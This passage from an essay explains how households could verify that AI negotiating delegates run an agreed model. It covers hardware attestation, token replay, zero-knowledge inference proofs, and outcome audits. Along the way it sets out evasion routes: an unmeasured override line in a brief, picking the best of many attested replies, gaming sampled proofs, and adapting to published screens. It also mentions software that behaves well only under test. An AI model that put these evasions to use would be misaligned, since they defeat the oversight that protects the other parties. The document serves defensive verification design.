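1. The households agree on one program that contains the whole baseline, including the model, the shared bargaining instructions, the permitted tools and the token limit. Anyone can compute the program's *hash*, a short string that changes if even one character of the program changes.
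2. The orchard owner starts the program in a protected environment. The hardware computes the hash of what it has loaded, which is known as the *measurement*.
3. The program reads her brief, which stays private.
4. When the delegate answers a message, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the message and the answer.
5. The grower's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the agreed hash, and confirms that the answer it received is the one in the document.

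In symbols, the answer is *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), where *f* is the program everyone knows, *x* is the incoming message and *s* is the secret brief. A valid document shows that *f* produced *r* from *x* and some brief that the grower never sees. The households also have to trust the hardware and the company behind it.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried this with AI agents on rented Amazon hardware. Their program ran a *guardrail*, a filter that checks an agent's replies for unsafe or false content. The protected environment made the filtering and the replies 25% to 38% slower. Signing took 0.1 seconds, and checking a signature took 0.005 seconds. The machine cost $0.19 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but only about $9 for a weekend. The checks caught every simulated attempt to change the guardrail's code,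 the signed document or the reply.

The document let a customer confirm that the filter had run, but it showed nothing about how capable the agent was. The agent loaded after the measurement so that its developer could keep the design secret, and its model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service. In the valley, the measured program has to include anything that affects bargaining strength. If the program calls an outside service, the attestation can show which service it called but not which model the service used. This is a serious gap, given how many of the resellers' endpoints failed Zhang and colleagues' identity check. Running a large model inside the protected environment would close the gap but would need a much more expensive machine.

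Jin and colleagues also warn against treating their evidence as proof of safety. One of their filters caught only 54% of unsafe content, and because its code is public, a malicious developer can search for ways around it. The orchard owner could likewise look for ways around the shared bargaining instructions. If her brief included the line "Ignore any earlier advice about conceding," the measurement would stay the same, because it doesn't cover the brief. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the unmeasured part to text that can't run as code. The valley's standard form would have to be stricter and accept only numbers and choices from a list, since ordinary text alone can change how a delegate bargains.

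### Replaying the talks

An inspector with a genuine copy of the agreed model could also rerun the talks and check whether it produces the same messages. Requiring an exact match doesn't work, because small rounding differences between computers can change a word, and one changed word alters everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model produced 80 different outputs across 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it was set to always pick the most likely token.

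Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for these differences. A model gives each possible next token a score, ℓ. The software adds a random number *g*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and chooses the token with the highest total:

*z* = ℓ + *T* × *g*

The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. An inspector who knows the seed can therefore work out almost exactly which tokens an honest delegate would have chosen. The check has five steps:

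1. The households fix the seed.
2. The delegate bargains and keeps a record of everything it reads and writes.
3. The inspector feeds the record into the genuine model. This is three to five times faster than writing the text again, because the model can process all of it at once.
4. For each token, a program subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. The difference is zero if the genuine model would have chosen the same token, and small if rounding tipped a close choice.
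5. The program averages the differences over many tokens and flags the delegate if the average is higher than in honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, with 8 to 30 billion weights, on 2,000 ordinary chat prompts. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a model's weights had been rounded to 4 bits, Token-DiFR detected it with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) within 300 tokens, or two to three messages in a negotiation. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a slightly higher temperature in the largest model when honest runs came from different kinds of hardware.

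These results are much better than those of the tests based on questions and replies. Token-DiFR takes only a few thousand tokens to detect even 8-bit rounding, which the rank-based test mostly missed, and it needs only one pass over each message.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned model. Replay would probably catch the buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained, because its opening offers were much lower than the untrained model's. A more careful cheat might change only the delegate's prices, which may be one or two tokens in a message of a hundred, and an average over all the tokens could hide the change. In the closest test, a simulated fault chose 1% of tokens at random from the few most likely. Token-DiFR detected this fault in the smaller Llama model but missed the mildest version in the largest model until the researchers gave more weight to rare, large differences.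 The valley's inspector could score the prices separately.

Replay requires the inspector to have the model's weights, so the households must either choose an open model or leave the checking to the company that owns the model. The inspector also has to read each household's brief, since the delegate's messages depend on it. The households could limit this loss of privacy by replaying only a random sample of delegates and choosing an inspector from outside the valley.

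A related method, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit rounding from only two tokens. The delegate's computer sends a compressed record of the model's internal state along with each message, and the inspector compares it with the genuine model's state. The method doesn't need a shared seed, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the message. The orchard owner could have a stronger model write her offers, run the text through the agreed model, and submit a genuine record. The method therefore can't verify parity unless the inspector also checks how the tokens were chosen.

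### Choosing among genuine replies

A principal can cheat even if the agreed model wrote every message. Suppose the orchard owner runs the approved program twenty times on the grower's latest offer, has a stronger model pick the best reply, and sends it with its attestation. The attestation is valid because the approved program did write the reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues' agents gained by choosing among drafts, so the owner could gain a lot this way.

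The remedy is to leave her only one valid reply. She would have to lock her brief before the talks, and a public draw would then set the seed. Her brief, the seed and the messages so far would determine what her delegate should write, so replay would expose any other reply. With attestation, the program would have to use the public seed and refuse to restart from an earlier point in the talks.

She can lock her brief without revealing it by adding some random characters to it and publishing the hash of the result. The random characters prevent anyone from guessing the contents by trying likely briefs. She has to publish the hash before she learns the seed, because otherwise she could privately try thousands of slightly different briefs and keep the one that does best with that seed.

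### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply without special hardware and without giving the checker the model's weights:

1. The model's developer, or anyone with the weights, publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights.
2. The computer running the delegate produces a reply and then a proof that the committed weights lead from the input to that reply.
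3. Anyone with the commitment, the input, the reply and the proof can check it, often on an ordinary processor.

The second step is difficult because the proof has to account for every intermediate calculation. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the checker test a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the checker picks a random number, and the prover has to give an answer that fits it. A prover who started with a false total would almost certainly fail. For other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it also hides the prover's private data.

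Until recently, these proofs took far too long to produce for a negotiation. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system, ZKTorch, that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions a preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token on one processor core. For zkLLM, Karvonen and colleagues multiply 803 seconds by 2,000 tokens and get 18 days. But Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the 803 seconds cover a single pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. The 18 days would apply only if the system produced a new proof every time the model added a token. Newer systems avoid much of this repetition by proving a whole sequence at once.

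| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 0.39 seconds, in a single pass |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.023 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 0.009 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and don't all prove the same thing, so the table shows only how large the improvement has been. FlashProve's time also reflects its type of model, which uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

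In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that hides the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes, and the same preparation can be used for about 16 million requests. Proving requires 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary use of the same model.

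The main obstacle for the valley is the 1,024-token limit, which Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes as far shorter than real conversations. A brief, the shared instructions and a weekend's offers wouldn't fit. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports no current plans to use it at Anthropic or other laboratories.

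*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for longer texts. It proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents, and one of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. The proof covers every token in the reply, the rule for when to stop, and the random choices, which come from a seed that the prover doesn't control. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof and doesn't check random choices.

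Suppose each delegate sends 100 messages over the weekend and every message, with its context, fits into 4,096 tokens. At Solberg's prices, proving them all costs $6.40 per household, or about $1,900 for the valley. With 16,384 tokens of context, the cost rises to roughly $28 per household. Each proof takes up 135 mebibytes, so the 30,000 proofs at the shorter context length would fill about 4 terabytes. Checking them all would take one processor core about 160 hours. None of this is prohibitive, and the valley could avoid most of the expense, storage and checking by proving only a random sample of messages, chosen after the delegates have sent them.

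Both systems prove that a version of the model ran using whole numbers instead of decimals. Sable's version and the original Qwen2.5 model had the same most likely next token 86% of the time. The mismatch would worry a customer who had paid for the original, but it matters less in the valley. If the households adopt the whole-number version as their baseline, their delegates are still equal, although the households may lose a little of the surplus if that version bargains less well.

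Privacy is a bigger problem. Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and FlashProve hides the weights but requires the checker to know the input, which would include the brief. Someone would therefore have to read the briefs, as with replay, which takes much less computation if the model is open. A cryptographic proof still gives firmer evidence than replay, but it protects the household's secrets no better.

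*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a design that would hide a system's private instructions as well as its weights. Song works independently of Anthropic. The design could suit the valley if Song adapted it to let a household hide its brief while showing everyone that it used the agreed weights. The largest complete example so far uses a tiny model, with 0.6 billion weights.

To save work, Song's system proves only a random sample of the computation. At the default settings, someone could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. These limits may be acceptable to a customer worried about being given a cheaper model, because replacing a few tokens saves the provider very little. In a negotiation, however, replacing a few tokens could change the price a delegate offers.

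Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, face the same trade-off. They divided one run of a model with 70 billion weights into 163 parts and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. A delegate with different weights throughout would probably fail, since nearly every part would be wrong. But if a cheat could confine the false calculation to a single part in the middle, the sample would include that part less than 2% of the time. Lim and Yong also found that an attacker could keep trying until the sample missed the false part, if the worker's own data determined the sample. With the small model GPT-2, each attempt took about an eightieth of a second. As with the seed, the choice of sample has to come from outside, after the worker has committed to the calculation.

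### Proofs of fine-tuning

A proof that a delegate used the agreed weights already rules out secret fine-tuning. A proof of training shows how a model got its weights, which the households might need to know if they paid someone to train a better delegate for all of them. If the trainer were the orchard owner's cousin, the growers would want to know that the practice negotiations didn't teach the delegate to favour orchards.

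Xia and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, a system that can prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. It covers a form of training that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. A proof takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. When they ran the system with an input of 2,048 tokens, proving one step for the largest model took 327 seconds and didn't fit on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

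Proving a whole course of training would take far longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues' buyer practised in about 30,000 negotiations. If proving what the model learned from each one took only two minutes, one processor would need about six weeks to prove them all. Those proofs would still not cover the practice negotiations, which the model generated during training. It would take less computation to have the trainer work in a protected environment and provide an attestation.

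*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds a step, though Xia and colleagues' survey lists the model's size as not reported. The system shows that a model was trained from a public starting point, by a declared method, on data the trainer had committed to beforehand. The growers would still have to look at the data to see whether it favoured orchards.

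### What an identity credential adds

An identity credential is a signed statement that links a delegate to the person or organisation responsible for it. The valley could issue one to each household, and delegates would use it to sign their messages. Everyone would then know whose deposit to take after a failed inspection. Credentials would also stop a household from entering two delegates under different names and stop outsiders from making offers on somebody else's behalf.

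A credential does not show what a delegate can do. If the orchard owner replaces her model and keeps the same signing key, her messages will look as authentic as before. One solution is to create the key inside the protected environment, so that only the approved program can sign with it. A message would then show both who is responsible for the delegate and which program wrote it.

Standards for agents' identities are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. NIST used it to propose a project and ask for comments, not to set a standard. The paper mainly covers how an organisation can tell which agent is acting, on whose authority and with what permissions. Even with a finished standard of this kind, the households would still have to agree on their own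 way of proving capability.

### Bargaining only with proven delegates

Proof could also replace the penalty. Suppose the approved program refuses to bargain with any delegate that can't prove it is running the same program. In the two-party example, the surplus is 100, *g* is 10 and *k* is 2. A refusal leaves both sides with none of the surplus, and anyone who has augmented has also spent 2:

| | Grower runs the approved program | Grower augments |
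|---|---|---|
| **Orchard owner runs the approved program** | 50, 50 | 0, −2 |
| **Orchard owner augments** | −2, 0 | 48, 48 |

If the grower runs the approved program, the orchard owner gets 50 by doing the same and loses 2 by augmenting. Parity is now an equilibrium even in a single encounter, without a deposit or an inspector.

Without such a program, a threat to refuse would not be credible. A grower who discovered that the orchard owner had augmented would still get 40 by bargaining and nothing by refusing, so she would probably bargain. The program refuses for her, and she can't remove that rule without changing the program and failing the check herself. Like a published minimum demand, the rule works because the other side can verify it.

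The idea comes from *Program Equilibrium* (2004) by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A program can cooperate if the other is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by changing hers, because the programs would no longer match and the other player's would defect. Attestation gives delegates on different computers something close to the ability to read each other's programs, since comparing a measurement with an agreed hash checks whether two programs are identical.

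Requiring identical programs means that even a harmless correction to one copy would end cooperation. Each household could instead write its own program and have the others judge it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and the models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies. A household that accepted unfamiliar programs would have to spot the deceptive ones, so the valley is probably better off with one approved version and a fixed procedure for updating it.

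Mutual augmentation is also an equilibrium in the table. If the grower augments, the orchard owner gets 48 by augmenting and nothing by running the approved program. She expects to do better with the approved program only if she thinks the grower is more than 48% likely to run it too.

Promises should help with this, even though they failed in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. An orchard owner who intends to augment has no reason to promise to run the approved program. If the grower believed her and ran the approved program, the delegates would refuse to bargain, and the orchard owner would lose 2 instead of gaining 48. In Aumann's game, by contrast, a player who planned to break her word still wanted the other player to believe her.

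The proof doesn't have to be perfect. If it exposes an augmented delegate with probability *d*, the orchard owner's expected payoff from augmenting against a grower who runs the approved program is 60(1 − *d*) − 2. This is no more than 50 when *d* is at least about 13%. Even a poor check would deter her because refusal is such a severe punishment.

It is just as severe when honest equipment fails. If technical faults make 1% of honest proofs fail, about 2% of honest pairs get no agreement. Each side then loses 1 on average, half of what parity saves it. With three hundred households and a single release schedule, somebody's proof would fail in almost every season, and the whole valley would fall back on the default schedule.

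The households could allow a second attempt or replace a delegate that fails with an approved one with the same brief. Under the second rule, the orchard owner loses only her 2 if the check exposes her, so *d* has to be at least 80% to deter her. Attestation and replay can probably reach that level against a replaced or retrained model, but *d* could be close to zero for forms of help that leave the delegate unchanged.

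### Help that happens before the proof

A principal must be able to send her delegate private wishes, and the evidence doesn't show who helped her write them. The orchard owner can describe her trees to a stronger model, copy its answers into the form and start the approved program. The measurement will be correct, the replay will match, and a cryptographic proof will pass, because her delegate is the program she claims it is.

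The approved program can at least block later help by rejecting all messages from the principal after the talks begin, but she could not then correct a mistake in her brief.

A common baseline makes it easier to prepare for the talks. If the valley uses an open model and everyone has the approved program, the orchard owner can rehearse against exact copies of the other delegates, using any brief they might have. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At $3 per million, a thousand rehearsals of 20,000 tokens each would cost her $60. A closed model that runs only during the talks would prevent these rehearsals, but then the households couldn't replay the talks themselves.

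A strict form stops her from using what she learns to write tactics, but she can still use it to choose more profitable lies. In the first example with the grower, the best schedule was worth 150, the grower's fallback was 40 and the orchard owner's was 20. If both delegates believe what the forms say and split the gains evenly, an orchard owner who claims a fallback of *c* gets

*c* + (150 − 40 − *c*)/2 = 55 + *c*/2

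If she honestly claims 20, she gets 65. Each extra 1 she claims brings her another 0.5, up to a claim of 110, beyond which there appears to be nothing to gain from an agreement. If she claims 100, she gets 105, which is 40 more than she would get by being honest, and the grower gets 45.

She risks exaggerating so much that she ends up with no agreement. She needs a good estimate of the grower's fallback to judge how much she can exaggerate, and a stronger model could help with that. If the grower gets similar advice, their combined claims may exceed 150, and the two delegates will honestly conclude that no agreement is worthwhile.

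The households can check some claims before the talks. They can check a claim about a well, for example, by inspecting the well and usually the driller's bill. They have no similar way to check how much a family would give up to keep trout in the river.

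## Auditing the outcomes of negotiations

An auditor can also examine what the delegates won instead of the delegates themselves. If the orchard owner keeps getting more than her wishes and fallback would explain, she may have strengthened her delegate with a better model, coaching or extra computation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), which studies software that may be keeping prices high, describes levels of access an authority might have, from all the code and training data to only part of the price history. Less access makes cheating harder to detect but protects firms' secrets. An outcome audit in the valley needs only the households' forms and the agreements.

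### Predicting an honest result

The auditor first has to work out what an honest delegate would have got. In the first example with the vegetable grower, the orchard owner would get 65 if the delegates were evenly matched. She gets 74 with her secretly improved delegate, so her excess is 9.

The figure of 65 comes from Nash's solution, but real delegates may not follow it, because language models often give too little weight to fallbacks. The auditor would do better to run the agreed model on many invented forms and record what a household with given wishes and a given fallback usually gets.

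After *n* deals, the auditor averages the excesses and calculates

*z* = average excess × √*n* / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of a single honest result around its prediction. An honest household has a 5% chance of scoring above 1.645, so the auditor could flag anyone who does. This has one clear advantage over waiting for complaints, because each neighbour's loss may be too small to notice, while the owner's gain is all in one place.

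### How many deals the auditor needs

Suppose an augmented delegate gains $2.68 per deal, as Opus sellers did in *Project Deal*, and σ is $10. To have an 80% chance of catching it with a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor needs

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 10 / 2.68)² ≈ 87 deals

The $10 is a reasonable assumption. Anthropic compared 44 items that Opus sold in one market and Haiku sold in another. The average difference was $3.64 (p = 0.011), which implies a standard deviation of about $9 for the difference between two sales of the same item.

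The 87 deals are enough to test one person whom the auditor already suspects. If the auditor tests all 69 participants at the 5% level, there is a 97% chance of flagging at least one even if everyone is honest. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor has to test each person at about the 0.07% level. The 1.645 in the formula then becomes about 3.18, and each person needs about 225 deals.

*Project Deal* produced 186 deals among 69 people, or about five each, counting both purchases and sales. At that rate, testing a single suspect would take 16 such markets, and screening everyone would take 42. With five deals, the 5% test would catch an augmented delegate about 15% of the time. Anthropic found the difference between the models, but it pooled 782 deals from four markets and knew which model had made each one.

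Pooling also makes it much easier to catch a provider that has strengthened all its clients. Suppose half the people in a market like *Project Deal* use one provider and half use another. If deals form at random, about 94 of the 186 will be between clients of different providers, which is just enough to detect a $2.68 advantage. But the auditor has to know who uses which provider, so pooling wouldn't expose a secret coalition of neighbours.

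### Other reasons for a good result

Luck averages out over many deals, but a household's other advantages may not, and auditing more deals makes those advantages look more suspicious. If an honest household gains $2.68 per deal because it briefs its delegate well, an audit of 87 deals will flag it 80% of the time, the same rate as if it had gained that amount by cheating.

Skill at writing instructions, which Imas and colleagues call machine fluency, is probably the hardest of these to separate from augmentation. Better alternatives are easier to allow for if the auditor knows about them. The auditor should predict a better outcome for an owner who has drilled a well. If she drilled it after completing the form, her result will exceed the prediction and the auditor won't know why.

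Selling prices alone can mislead an auditor. In *Project Deal*, the sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got higher prices and might have drawn suspicion, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews, which accounted for most of the difference. An auditor who judges each deal separately will also miss any advantage that comes from choosing the right partner.

Lies are a worse problem for the audit because they change the auditor's prediction. If the orchard owner falsely claims to have a well, the auditor works from the same form, predicts the higher result that the lie brings her, and finds no excess.

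### Screens for rigged bidding

Competition authorities face a similar problem when they look for cartels in public contracts, because a price, whether low or high, may honestly reflect a firm's costs. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) presents tests that don't require knowing those costs. In Japanese auctions where the lowest bid wins, it found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one. The winner could therefore have charged more and still won, so competing firms would not keep bidding this way. Extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition regardless of what the firms know.

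One test in *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) uses Japanese auctions from 2003 to 2005 in which every bid exceeded a secret maximum, so the firms had to bid again. If two competing firms had almost tied, each should have had about an even chance of being lower the second time. But the lowest bidder stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even after near ties, while the second- and third-lowest bidders changed places about half the time. Both results are what one would expect if a cartel had chosen the winner and the other firms were submitting bids meant to lose.

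The other test compares bidders who narrowly won an auction with bidders who narrowly lost. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed that each school district's existing milk supplier would keep its contract. Even in close auctions, the winners there were much more likely than the losers to be the existing supplier. In the rest of Ohio, narrow winners and narrow losers were about equally likely to be the existing supplier. The test therefore flagged the known cartel and did not flag the other auctions.

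A similar test for delegates would look for results that honest differences between households can't produce. A household that writes good briefs should do better against everyone, but members of a coalition with a shared improvement gain only against outsiders and split the surplus evenly with each other. An auditor could look for groups with that pattern. It's less clear how an auditor could tell an orchard owner who secretly strengthened a delegate alone from an unusually skilful neighbour.

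Firms can also learn to avoid a screen. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) identified 242 Japanese construction firms with suspicious bids and sent a random subset a letter explaining the test and its result. Those firms then passed the test, while it continued to flag the others. But their bid levels didn't change significantly, more of their bids were too high to have a chance of winning, and another test still indicated collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably went on colluding and concealed the evidence.

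If the valley publishes its formula, the orchard owner can adapt to it too. She is in a weaker position than the cartel, because the auditor measures her profit directly and she can pass only by taking less. But with five deals, she can take an average of about $7 more per deal than predicted before the 5% test flags her, so the test barely restricts her.

Audits that look at one agent at a time cannot detect some forms of collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) considers bidding agents whose bids look normal when each agent is examined alone but tend to be high or low together. Suppose two agents each bid anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller gets two-thirds on average if they bid independently, but only half if they always bid the same. A test of one agent's bids that flags 5% of honest agents will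 also flag 5% of these colluding agents, however much data it has.

Comparing agents with each other does reveal the connection, but honest agents can be connected too. In 24 days of auction data from the Ethereum blockchain, Xu and colleagues found that to keep false alarms to 5%, a screen would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. They also had 20 language models bid under three prompts each. After adjusting for public information, they found an average correlation of 0.053 between two copies of the same model and almost zero between different models. Parity puts every household on the same model, so the valley's auditor should expect some similarity among honest delegates. Ordinary augmentation is easier to detect than this kind of coordination, because it raises the augmenter's own average.

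### Audits of pricing algorithms

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing pricing software using the data it logs while in use. They distrust test runs partly because software may behave well only during tests, and they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example.

Their audit measures *calibrated regret*. For every price the seller used, the auditor asks which single replacement would have earned the most on those occasions. The regret is the average extra profit from making all the best replacements:

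regret = max over σ of the average of [(σ(*p*) − *c*) × *x*(σ(*p*)) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)]

Here *p* is the actual price, σ(*p*) its replacement, *c* the seller's cost and *x* the amount sold at a given price. A seller who responds well to the market has little regret, while one in a price-fixing arrangement has more because she could have increased her earnings by undercutting the others.

The auditor can't see what would have sold at other prices, so the software has to choose its prices at random with recorded probabilities. If it charges a price 5% of the time, the auditor multiplies the sales at that price by 20 to represent the occasions when it charged something else. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough to separate sellers whose regret is at most *r* from those whose regret is at least 2*r*:

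*T* = 2 × ln(2*m*²/α) × (*m* × *P*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

There are *m* possible prices up to a maximum of *P*, each with a probability of at least π, and α is the chance of error. For ten prices up to 1, with the permitted regret *r* at 0.1 and both π and α at 5%, *T* is about 73 million. A smaller sample may well be enough in practice, but halving the permitted regret quadruples the bound. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) restates the same relationship. Households that bargain once a season won't produce that much data, though software that sets prices all day may eventually do so.

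Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped the requirement that sellers try every price. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the worst case consistent with the available data. They also showed how much the audit's result depends on knowing the seller's cost. In each of 100 simulations, two sellers using a common learning algorithm competed for a million rounds. Prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. With the first seller's true cost of 0.1, the estimated regret was about 0.012, too high to pass an audit with a limit of 0.006. With an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003, so the seller would pass if the auditor considered that cost plausible. An orchard owner who invents a fallback benefits in the same way.

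A regret audit flags agents that miss profitable opportunities, which could help detect delegates that collude. It's the wrong test for private augmentation, because a strengthened delegate misses fewer of these opportunities than the agreed model would. To find augmentation, the auditor has to check whether a delegate negotiates too well to be the agreed model.

### Computer help in chess

Chess organisers look for players who secretly get help from computer programs. Programs play far better than any human, so a player with a hidden phone can gain a great advantage. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan has worked for years on a statistical test of whether a player's moves match those of strong programs too closely. According to *Littlewood's Law* (2013), the test does not require observing the player.

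The test starts from the player's official rating. A program evaluates every legal move in each position, and Regan's model estimates how likely a player of that rating is to choose each one. The basic version in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* is

*p* = *p*₁ × exp(−(δ/*s*)^*c*)

where *p*₁ is the probability of the best move, δ measures how much worse the move in question is, and *s* and *c* describe the player. A low *s* means that the player notices small differences between moves, and a high *c* means that the player rarely makes large mistakes. Adding up the probabilities gives the number of times an honest player should agree with the program. The *z*-score shows how far the real number exceeds it, after a correction because, as *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* notes, successive decisions aren't independent.

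Regan sets a high standard of proof. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* explains that an honest player reaches a score of 4 about once in 31,574 performances, so about three in 100,000 honest performances would reach it by chance. In *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, he treats a score as sufficient evidence on its own only if it is above 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5. A lower score can support other evidence or give arbiters a hint during the event. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) tells arbiters that the international federation, FIDE, also separates an initial screening from a full test.

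By the standard of 5, the auditor would need about 475 deals to have an 80% chance of catching a delegate with the $2.68 advantage. But even with five deals, the weaker 5% test flags augmented delegates about three times as often as honest ones, so the valley could reasonably inspect flagged delegates in addition to those chosen by lot.

Chess also has more data, because a single game contains dozens of decisions and a program can evaluate every one. Even so, one tournament gives only a rough estimate of a player's strength. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place in Montreal in 1979 with 12 points from 18 games each. From their moves, Regan estimated Karpov's playing strength at 2625, give or take 155 rating points, and Tal's at 2730, give or take 185.

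Judging individual offers instead of finished deals would give the valley's auditor many more observations. But no program can identify the best offer in a negotiation as reliably as a chess program can identify a good move. The auditor has one advantage over Regan, because the agreed model should stay the same, while a chess player may have improved honestly since the last rating.

### Why few flags may not mean few cheats

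Anti-doping tests show that the number of detected cheats can be misleadingly low. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a medical review, describes a survey by Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, published in 2018, of 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011. At the World Athletics Championships, an estimated 43.6% of athletes had doped in the past year, but only 0.5% of the official biological tests were positive. At the Pan-Arab Games, an estimated 57.1% had doped, and 3.6% of the tests were positive.

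The comparison isn't exact, because athletes may have stopped doping long enough before the competition to test negative. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the survey estimates, and *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) compared two survey methods. But even a tenth of the World Championships estimate would be almost nine times the rate of positive tests.

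The survey used a *randomised response* method, which hides what any individual's answer means. The valley's 300 households could do something similar. Each privately rolls a die, answers "yes" if it shows a six, and otherwise says truthfully whether it has augmented its delegate. About 50 households will say yes because of the die. If 100 say yes in total, the other 50 probably come from the 250 that answered the question. That means about 20% of households have cheated, give or take six or seven percentage points, but nobody can tell which ones. Some cheats might still say no, but the households would have a better idea of whether few flags meant that parity was working.

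### Rerunning the talks

Chassang and Kawai point out that suspicious bids alone often aren't enough for legal action, but a buyer who suspects a cartel can change the auction to make collusion harder. The valley's households could likewise correct a suspicious settlement without punishing anyone.

Karvonen and colleagues' replay method checks whether the agreed model wrote a recorded message. An auditor can also rerun the entire negotiation:

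1. The households lock their forms before the talks.
2. Their delegates bargain and reach a provisional settlement.
3. Somebody with no stake in the result gives the same forms to certified baseline delegates and has them bargain many times, with random seeds from a public draw.
4. The auditor averages what each household gets in the reruns, using its fallback whenever the talks fail.
5. The households pay each other enough to move the provisional settlement towards those averages.

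In the two-party example with a surplus of 100, the orchard owner's augmented delegate gets 60 and the grower's delegate gets 40. Each party averages 50 in the reruns, so the owner pays the grower 10. She also spent 2 on the augmentation, which leaves her with 48. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the owner cheated or was lucky, and the owner doesn't lose a deposit or her reputation.

A partial correction can remove the incentive to augment. If the correction removes a share *w* of the difference, the owner's net gain from augmenting is (1 − *w*)*g* − *k*. With *g* = 10 and *k* = 2, she gains nothing once *w* reaches 80%.

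One rerun would be a poor guide because the agreed model doesn't reach the same settlement every time. A full correction based on one rerun would replace one lucky or unlucky result with another. The error in the average falls with the square root of the number of reruns. If results have a standard deviation of 15, it takes 225 reruns to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 1. For Liang and Xu's contracts, where the standard deviation is 29, it would take 841.

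The reruns are probably affordable. If each of the 300 delegates uses 20,000 tokens per rerun, at $3 per million tokens, one rerun costs $18 and 225 cost about $4,050, or $13.50 per household. Honest households also benefit, because a full correction makes their results depend much less on luck.

### Keeping a better schedule

Full correction would make the live talks pointless if it also replaced the release schedule they produced. It would be better to keep that schedule when its total value is higher, and correct only how the households divide that value. Each household could receive its average from the reruns plus an equal share of any improvement in the total.

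In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, a seller who secretly switched to GPT-5.2 gained $154 while the buyer lost $93. Under this rule, the buyer would first get the $93 back. The two would then split the remaining $61, which came from a better contract, so each would finish about $30 above the baseline. The seller might still find the switch worthwhile, but the buyer would have no reason to object. Both delegates would also have the same aim in the live talks, since each could gain only by increasing the total.

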